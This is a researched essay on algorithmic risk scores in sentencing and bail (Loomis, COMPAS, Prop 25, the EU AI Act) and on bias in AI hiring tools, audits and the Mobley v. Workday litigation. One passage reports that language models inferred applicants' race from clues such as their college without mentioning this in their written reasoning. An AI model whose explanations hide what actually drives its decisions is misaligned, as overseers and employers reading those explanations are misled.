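This reply covers the facts that go into the score and the resulting number, but not the rule that connects them. On this reasoning, a defendant in the invented county with three risk factors could confirm that he had an earlier conviction and that his computed risk was 43%. He could not learn that an earlier conviction counted for nearly twice as much as a pending charge, so he could challenge a clerk's typing error but not a badly chosen weight.

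Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence based mainly on the score would raise a constitutional problem. But it thought a score considered alongside other facts gave the judge fuller information, and it repeated its earlier warning against conclusions that "seem to be intuitively correct". Research comparing formulas with expert judgment supports the court here. A judge who predicts from experience also reasons from a group, the defendants she remembers, and usually does so less consistently than a formula.

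Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS used sex as a factor. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

The court upheld his sentence but set limits on how judges may use the tool:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
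- The score may be relevant to whether an offender can be "supervised safely and effectively in the community", but it may not be the deciding factor.
- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.

It also ordered that every sentencing report with a COMPAS score carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
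- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it against Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole.

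Two justices wrote separate opinions. One was concerned that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. The other wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. But the court had refused, without comment, a brief in which Northpointe offered to explain the tool's history and accuracy.

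### Whether the score only advises

The company behind COMPAS announced the decision in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The ruling gave users of risk scores a convenient defence, because they can cite a score as a reason for a decision and later say that it only corroborated other findings. At Loomis's sentencing, the prosecutor cited the high scores as a reason for a tougher sentence, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said that he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

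A defendant has good reason to demand to know how a risk score works if it can change the sentence, and the state has little reason to show the judge a score that can't. In Loomis's case, the court answered that a score can properly reinforce a conclusion that other facts support. Judges treat many kinds of evidence this way, and it would be odd to exclude a tested forecast while admitting a probation officer's impression. But reinforcement matters most when the judge is unsure, which is also when it is hardest to tell afterwards what decided the sentence. The court relied heavily on the sentencing judge's own account of what he would have done without the score.

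The court's limits are also hard to apply. A judge choosing between prison and probation has to decide whether the offender can live safely in the community. Under the ruling, the judge may consider the score in answering that question but not in deciding whether to imprison the offender, though the first answer often determines the second.

The defence holds only if judges can treat a score as advice and give it the right weight. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) writes that a computer's recommendation may have "an air of rationality or infallibility". He adds that officials may lack the time or skill to do more than approve it, and that following it can reduce their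 responsibility. Judges interviewed by Esthappan admitted citing scores to protect themselves from blame, which suggests that this last concern is justified.

Most judges do not follow risk scores blindly. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied often overruled the formula. In the Dane County trial, the score seems to have changed the judge's decision in only about one case in eighteen, though the judge could not have known which ones.

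The Wisconsin court relied on warnings to limit the influence of risk scores. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the same title, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about bail. Participants got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the machine was. Participants followed the advice less only when the researchers combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for right answers. Even then, they tended to ignore the advice when it was closer to the truth.

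The participants were lay people making bail decisions on paper. Professional judges may take a court's warning more seriously, or they may stop reading a paragraph that appears in every file. A bigger problem is that the warnings do not give judges enough information to act on. A judge who reads that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk might decide to lower the scores of black defendants. But in Broward County a flag was right slightly more often for black defendants than for white ones, so lowering black defendants' scores would have made the forecasts less accurate. A judge who ignored the warning would have left the gap in false positive rates unchanged.

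One of the concurring justices proposed requiring judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the case. This stronger safeguard would take more of a judge's time, but it would give an appeal court something to examine besides the judge's assurance.

### The reformers change their minds

Some of the strongest advocates of reducing jail populations came to oppose risk scores. In July 2018 more than a hundred organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, signed *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They called for an end to money bail and the release of most defendants without any scoring. They wrote that the tools "may seem objective or neutral" but lend courts an undeserved appearance of impartiality. They considered the decision about how much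 risk justifies jail "fundamentally political and not empirically derived", and wanted officials to say so openly.

The signatories asked that any county keeping a risk-scoring tool let defence lawyers inspect and challenge it, and never let it recommend detention. A high score would lead only to a full hearing, in which the prosecution had to prove that the defendant was dangerous. This proposal would remove most of the difficulty in *Loomis*, because the state could no longer use a secret score to argue for locking someone up.

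The next day the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had paid for the Public Safety Assessment, replied that it shared many of the coalition's goals and that the tools still had a valuable role in reducing unjust detention. Five organisations of defence lawyers had endorsed validated tools in May 2017, but in March 2019 they moved towards the coalition's position. Their *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) left the choice to local defenders and communities and stressed that the tools might not correct existing racial bias.

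In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute said it had been wrong to make risk scores part of its programme. It said the data behind every tool reflect unequal treatment by police and courts, however good the statistics. It added that some places had released many more people after adopting the tools but many had not, and that racial disparities had persisted in both. Where reform had worked, the institute now credited officials' commitment to jailing fewer people and practical help such as transport to court. Kentucky's experience fits this, since its judges responded to a rule about bail and gradually returned to their earlier practice when nobody enforced it. The institute later wrote that scores add "a veneer of scientific objectivity" to weak guesses, in a report quoted by the campaign group Mapping Pretrial Injustice in *PJI's new anti-RAT report*.

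Risk scores can fairly be called weak predictors of violence. The Intercept reports that in Cook County, Illinois, 99% of defendants whom the Public Safety Assessment rated high risk and who were released before trial were not charged with a new violent crime, almost the same share as among those with lower scores.

Defenders of the tools reply that judges guess too. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, published by Law360, argues that good data, carefully analysed, are "far superior to going with one's gut", and that the real problem may be judges' reluctance to release people. NAPSA, the association of pretrial agencies, whose members run the tools, concluded in *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) that most studies had found no bias in them. Such findings depend heavily on which kind of bias a study looked for, since COMPAS passes the test of calibration but fails the test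 of equal error rates. Critics propose releasing most people without a forecast, which avoids the comparison with judges but leaves judges to make the remaining decisions themselves.

### Proposition 25

California's voters chose between money bail and risk scores. Under Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018, counties would have released most people held for misdemeanours within 12 hours without bail. They would have scored people facing felony charges for risk. Those at low or moderate risk could have gone free, while those at high risk would have stayed in jail until their first court appearance. The bail industry forced a referendum, and the law never took effect. In November 2020, 55.4% of voters rejected it, according to the unofficial count in the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California's cash bail system, is rejected* (2020).

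The bail industry, which collected about $560 million in fees in 2018, spent more than $10 million to defeat the law and keep its business, and more than two dozen sheriffs joined it. Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California opposed the law because they expected it to jail more people. Both camps attacked the algorithm. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (2020), by Jeffrey Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, said that the tools harmed defendants. The state's official voter guide, *Prop 25*, carried a warning about "computer-based profiling" signed by the president of the state NAACP and the director of a crime victims' group. *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020), by Human Rights Watch, objected to the "false veneer of scientific objectivity" and pointed out that whoever controlled a tool could move the cut-off and lock up as many people as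 they wanted.

The opponents disagreed about who would have too much power under the new law. Their argument in the voter guide warned of extra hearings to overrule a computer's decision, while Human Rights Watch said that judges would have nearly unlimited discretion to jail people. Supporters answered in the guide with the defence from *Loomis*: "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." Judges would have made the final decision, but a high score would have kept someone in jail until a judge heard the case.

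The promise of consistency was also weak. Each of California's 58 counties could have chosen its own algorithm, according to Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020), so the same defendant might have been rated high risk in one county and moderate risk in another.

The vote is poor evidence of what Californians thought about algorithms, because the same ballot question also covered money bail, crime and public spending. The result left money bail in place, but it didn't end the use of risk scores, since the referendum was about making them compulsory and some counties already used them, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

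### The European ban

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature by banning some predictions of crime. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prohibits using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. The legislators explained in *Recital 42* that, under the presumption of innocence, the state should judge people on what they have done, not on what a machine predicts from facts such as their nationality, address, debts or type of car. Holder raised a similar objection in 2014, but his did not have legal force.

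The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Congress had used "objective" to describe the method, but European legislators used it to describe the facts, so even a validated formula cannot make up for a lack of evidence of conduct.

The word "solely" can still leave many tools outside the ban. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives one example of a banned use: police predicting riots or terrorism only from biometric data such as facial features. Few real tools are that crude. The ban also generally doesn't cover companies that profile customers to protect themselves, for instance by looking for financial irregularities, according to the law firm Freshfields.

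It is unclear whether the EU AI Act would allow a tool like COMPAS. Some of its questions, such as whether a parent went to jail, ask about personal characteristics that the recital rules out as a sole basis for judging people. But it also uses convictions and arrests, which an official can verify. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, reads the exemption as covering assessments of reoffending as well as offending. On that reading, a score that helps an official assess a convicted person would probably be lawful. Arrests are a harder case because, although they are easy to verify, an arrest is "something the state does to you", as Mayson told The Intercept. The exemption also depends on a human making the assessment, so it rests on the same assumption as *Loomis*, that a person who receives a score will weigh it independently.

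The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. Regulators have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the guidelines appeared, however, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action. The United States has no federal ban of this kind, and the First Step Act still requires the government to score every federal prisoner.

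## Whether software that cannot see race or sex can discriminate

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court let COMPAS take account of sex because that made the scores more accurate. Companies that sell hiring tools instead defend them by saying the software can't discriminate by race, sex or age because it never receives that information.

Workday said in June 2026 that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In March it had told HR Dive (2026) that it did not train its recruiting tools to use or even identify such traits. Loren Larsen, chief technology officer of HireVue, an American company that sells recorded video interviews and software to score them, went further in 2019. He told the Washington Post that interviewers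 reject people all the time over their looks, their shoes or how they tuck in their shirts, and that algorithms eliminate most of this.

A developer can easily leave an applicant's sex out of the data that software receives. A vendor who concludes that the software therefore can't discriminate is assuming that the remaining data reveal little about sex or race, and that neither influenced the past decisions used to train the software. Both assumptions are often wrong in hiring.

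### How group membership gets back in

Suppose a company has files on 1,000 past applicants, half of them men and half women, all equally able to do the job. Its managers hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The company deletes names and sex from the files and trains a model to predict whom the managers hired. The files still show whether each applicant played rugby at university, which the managers ignored when hiring.

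| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Hired by the managers | 200 | 100 |
| Played rugby | 240 | 60 |
| Rugby players hired | 96 | 12 |
| Others hired | 104 | 88 |

The managers hired 108 of the 300 rugby players, or 36%, and 192 of the 700 other applicants, or 27%. A model trained on these decisions with rugby as its only input will therefore score rugby players higher. If the company uses the model to pick 300 people from a similar set of new applicants, it will pick all the rugby players, 240 men and 60 women. The managers hired men at twice the rate of women, but the model, which has no data on sex, picks men at four times the rate. The gap grows because the company turns a small difference in scores into a yes or a no.

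The company could delete rugby too, but a real CV holds hundreds of weaker clues to sex, such as other hobbies, college and years out of work, and a model can combine them. Keeping sex in the data would help more. Managers hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women, whether or not they played rugby. A model given both facts would therefore give weight only to sex, and the company could then remove the effect of sex from the scores. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a method of this kind in 2011. Vendors have a legal reason to be wary of it, since it requires them to handle facts they promise not to use.

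Hiding race or sex works better when the judge has not been trained on biased decisions. Many orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse found in 2000 that screens helped women, although later critics thought the estimates too noisy to be sure. The jury judges the playing it hears, whereas the model in the example imitates managers who knew which applicants were women. If the company had trained it on an unbiased measure of how well people worked, rugby would have predicted nothing.

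In an early case from the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applications, based on earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal, as quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, said that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. The application form did not ask about race, but it did ask for a surname and place of birth.

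### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon had the same problem with a tool it began building in 2014, Reuters reported in October 2018, citing five people who knew the project. The team trained a program to rate applicants from one to five stars, using ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them by men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the ratings for software jobs favoured men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured CVs with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

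Amazon's engineers made the program neutral towards the terms they had found, but could not guarantee that it wouldn't sort people by other terms. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

The Amazon case doesn't show that hiring software discriminated against real applicants, though people often cite it as proof. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random, so bias wasn't its only fault. The case is better evidence that bias is hard to remove from such software. Amazon's engineers had the code, the data and a strong wish to fix the problem, but they still couldn't promise that they had found every proxy.

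### From faces to words

HireVue's software scored video as well as words, and the Washington Post reported in 2019 that facial movements could make up 29% of an applicant's score. The recording usually showed an applicant's race and sex, so nobody had to enter them. That November, the privacy group EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate. EPIC argued that applicants could not check a secret and unproven score, and that HireVue had misled the public by denying that it used facial recognition.

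In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis when it publicised an audit it had commissioned. The company said that faces added little to its predictions for most jobs now that software could analyse language well. This was a sensible reason to stop, but it also suggests that many applicants' scores had depended partly on something with little bearing on the work.

Analysing words removes the most obvious clue to race but not every clue, because software must first turn speech into text. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but if a gap remains, a scoring program that treats every transcript alike would still get worse transcripts for one group than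 for another.

### Swapping the names on résumés

Researchers have long tested employers by sending them similar applications under different names. In one of the largest American studies, published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively black names than those with distinctively white ones. On average, they contacted men and women at about the same rate.

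In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put different names on more than 500 résumés and had the models rank them against more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. In some comparisons, the models disfavoured names associated with black men in every test.

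In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Johann Gaebler and three colleagues asked several chat models to assess applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, changing the details that hinted at race and sex. The assessments differed moderately, mostly in favour of women and racial minorities.

Later audits are larger but also disagree. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and three colleagues had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while black men got lower ones. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

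*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of thirteen models that gave yes-or-no answers on matched résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, was the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, and the only one that favoured white candidates. It answered yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. These figures imply that there were about 48,000 pairs and that swapping the sex changed the answer in about one in twenty. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.12. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference between men and women.

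The kind of model explains part of the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which developers train to match texts. Most of the other audits used chat models, which developers also train on raters' preferences. In the thirteen-model audit, the models that favoured black candidates also tended to favour women, which would make sense if this later training pushed both preferences in the same direction. The audit can't prove this, because nobody compared the same model before and after that training.

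A model's bias can also depend on how the request is worded. In a 2025 paper on making language models fairer, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, always in favour of black over white and female over male candidates. The models could also infer race from clues such as the applicant's college, without mentioning this in their written reasoning. An employer that removes names and reads the model's explanations could therefore still miss the bias.

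*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varies the job advertisement as well as the applicant. The study had six models that anyone can download play job seekers and rate their interest in the job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used wording that hinted at exclusion without naming a group, black personas had the lowest scores, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Within each race, men and women differed by at most 0.16 points. Each of these averages comes from only 120 ratings across the six models. A low score may be a realistic guess about how a black reader would react to such an advertisement, so it is weaker evidence that the models would reject black applicants.

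*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tests résumés with no name, a comparison most audits leave out. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job higher when either kind of name was added. An audit that compared only men with women could miss both effects. The paper also found that some models that seemed unbiased were matching keywords and could not judge the résumés. A program that can't tell good applicants from bad ones may treat every group alike for that reason.

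Audits have consistently found that many language models change their scores when only a name changes. The audits differ on who benefits, so an employer can't assume that its model favors the same group as one in a published test. Bias in either direction can be illegal in the United States. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as anyone else when they sue for discrimination.

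A name swap is also a narrow test. The rugby model never receives a name, so it would pass, yet it would still choose four men for every woman. These audits do not test complete products such as Workday's, which may remove names and use other models.

### Where software has helped

Defenders of hiring software can point to experiments in which real employers used it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants interviewed by a voice program reported sex discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by a person. Of the applicants allowed to choose, 78% picked the program. Reported discrimination isn't the same as actual discrimination, but it matters to employers who want people to finish their applications.

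Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Women were less likely than men to complete an application, and the gap narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. Evaluators gave women lower marks than men when they saw only the application materials, but not when they also saw the AI's score. In some cases, using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. The researchers calculated that the tool would have reduced the employer's diversity only if it had been substantially biased against women.

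The economist Bo Cowgill tested a model that a company had trained on its own hiring records, the same practice that failed at Amazon. Candidates picked by the model but not by human screeners were 14% more likely to pass an interview and receive an offer. The model also favoured people whom the screeners tended to overlook, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite university. Cowgill argues that this happens because human screeners are inconsistent as well as biased. They sometimes let an unusual candidate through almost by accident, and the records then show that such people do well. The records in the rugby example lack this information because they show whom managers hired but not how anyone performed.

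If screeners rarely let unusual candidates through, a program can be designed to look for them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman add a bonus to an applicant's score when the company has little experience of similar people. Suppose 30% of 1,000 past applicants with one kind of background succeeded, and 25% of 20 with another. An ordinary model would pick someone from the larger group. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in each estimate, is about 1.4 percentage points for the larger group and 9.7 for the smaller one. Adding one standard error to each score gives 31.4% and 34.7%, so the company interviews someone from the smaller group and learns from the result.

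Li and her co-authors tried this on a Fortune 500 company's past records of recruiting for professional jobs. The program improved the share of interviewed applicants who were hired, and it chose a more diverse group than the company's own recruiters did. An ordinary model also improved that share but picked far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. The study counted a job offer as success, so a bias shared by the company's interviewers would affect the measure too.

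### Whether a program is easier to catch

A manager accused of discrimination can give a respectable reason for each rejection and may sincerely believe it. A court then has to guess at motives from patterns in a few dozen decisions. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software could make discrimination much easier to detect. The choices that went into a score can be recorded. An investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and rerun the program, or run it on thousands of applicants and count whom it rejects.

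They also think it can be a mistake to forbid a program to use race. A grade or test score may predict something different for applicants who went to worse schools, and a model that uses race can adjust for that. A model that doesn't use race may underrate the people the ban is meant to protect. Lawyers would have to reconcile a model that uses race with laws against treating people differently because of race.

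In a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, said the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Changing one field was enough to expose the software because it used age directly. To find a proxy for race, sex or age, an investigator needs that information for many applicants, along with their results. The four authors recognise that their argument depends on rules that make companies keep such records and hand them over.

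### Mobley v. Workday

The main court test of the blindness defence began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied without success for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software. His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college for men, which strongly hinted at his race, sex and age. One employer rejected him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, though a simple rule set by the employer could also explain the rejection.

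Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint against Workday but let the plaintiff rewrite it. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024) allowed much of the new version to go ahead. Workday had argued that it was only a software vendor and that the law covers employers. Lin answered that the law also covers an employer's agents, and that Workday's customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants.

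At the hearing she had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically black colleges. If the employers didn't know and the vendor was not their agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She distinguished such a vendor from the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth, since the program's maker takes no part in the decision.

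Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, because knowing that a practice harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. She let his claim of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice appears neutral but harms a protected group more than others. Workday's statement that it does not train its tools on race does little to rebut this claim, though it is a good answer to the one she dismissed. She also found it plausible that the tools could detect from Mobley's college, graduation year and work history that he was black and over 40.

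She was deciding only whether his allegations would make a case if true, and she relied heavily on the number of rejections. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications sent through Workday and more than 27 million offers. At that rate, 100 applications would bring seven or eight offers. The odds vary enormously between jobs, though, so 100 rejections in a row are a reason to investigate but fall well short of proof.

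In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had not brought its own case against an employer's use of AI even before the federal government turned away from disparate impact in 2025. Enforcement therefore falls mostly to private lawsuits.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead provisionally on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," she replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The group includes only applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that it leaves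 out people rejected under criteria an employer set itself.

The plaintiffs also tried to bring a claim about proxies for disability. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, joined the case later. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim because it gave no facts about how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Three weeks later, the plaintiffs responded that hiring tools can pick up employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and can then screen people out because of their health.

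On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss the new version. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs had no permission to add the new theory, and Lin held only that they did, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood show in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Headlines nevertheless presented this as a ruling on "proxy indicators". Workday had not argued that the allegations were too weak, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, whose speakers include the same three lawyers. The theory is plausible because a program can easily use a gap in a CV, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's software uses gaps this way. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a separate ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

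Workday's *Trust by Design* also states that the company's AI does not make hiring decisions and is not designed to reject candidates automatically. According to Mobley's complaint, though, the company's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". One of the disputed features compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Such a rating can influence recruiters even if they make every final choice. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI or with an unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

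The lawsuit has also tested the argument that discrimination is easier to find in software. In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for the data on applicants held in Workday's systems, and the court refused because the data belong to the employers. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of the skills-matching feature were privileged, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday may be right that it tests its products rigorously and that there is no evidence of harm, but the plaintiffs can't examine those tests.

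In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence its AI ever scored them.

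Workday's strongest argument is about causation. It says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the software were to blame, applicants should do worse at the 112. But almost everyone who applies for many jobs gets rejections or no reply, so the relevant comparison is between the failure rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer. Those rates can't be calculated from the reports of people who joined a lawsuit.

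The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Vendors present leaving a trait out of the records as protection against discrimination, but it also makes it hard to count how many people with that trait the software rejects. Age can often be estimated from a graduation year, as Mobley's could, but the plaintiffs would need the applications to do that. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

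## Whether an audit can show a hiring tool is unbiased

When Mobley's lawyers asked for Workday's bias tests, the court ruled that the company could keep them private. Other vendors advertise theirs. A vendor can say that an outside expert has audited its tool, instead of asking customers to take its word that the tool is unbiased. The value of that statement depends on what the expert tested and who paid for the audit.

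New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies under this reading only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses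 it to overrule another conclusion.

An employer who says that recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV is therefore not covered by the law, while another employer using the same software may be. In a criminal case involving a risk score, the claim that the software "only advises" helped to defend the sentence on appeal, but in hiring the same claim can mean that nobody tests the software. The law's definition depends on the weight an employer says it gives the score, though the score's real influence may be greater, as Wilson and Caliskan's experiment with a biased AI suggests.

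The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, although the employer pays for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave much open, including how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

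Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Employers can keep using the tool whatever the audit finds, because the law sets no pass mark. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job advertisement.

### Working out the impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70.

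The four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal guideline, generally treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a practice harms a group. This rule of thumb doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the tool in this example treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 2,000 men and 1,000 women, the same ratio would almost never arise by chance.

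The impact ratio can catch discrimination that a name swap misses. The model that favoured rugby players picked 240 of 500 men and 60 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.25. An auditor could calculate this without inspecting the software.

But the ratio also leaves out a great deal:

- **Whether the tool picks good workers.** A program that drew names from a hat would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large pool. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, objects that the audits don't check whether a tool works as advertised or measures the abilities a job needs.
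- **Age and disability.** The law requires no figures on either. An audit of the iTutorGroup software, which the federal regulator said rejected older applicants, would have had no line for age.
- **People who never applied.** If an advertisement puts off most women, the few who apply may be unusually strong, and the ratio may look excellent.
- **Differences between applicants.** If more of the men hold a licence that the job requires, a fair tool may have a low ratio.

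For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median score of everyone tested. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the published figure would still be 0.92.

The city also lets employers pool their records with those of others who use the same tool. If one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another selects 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the pooled ratio is 1, although each employer's own ratio is 0.50.

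### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, because the researchers drew most of it from employers that had hired Cornell graduates.

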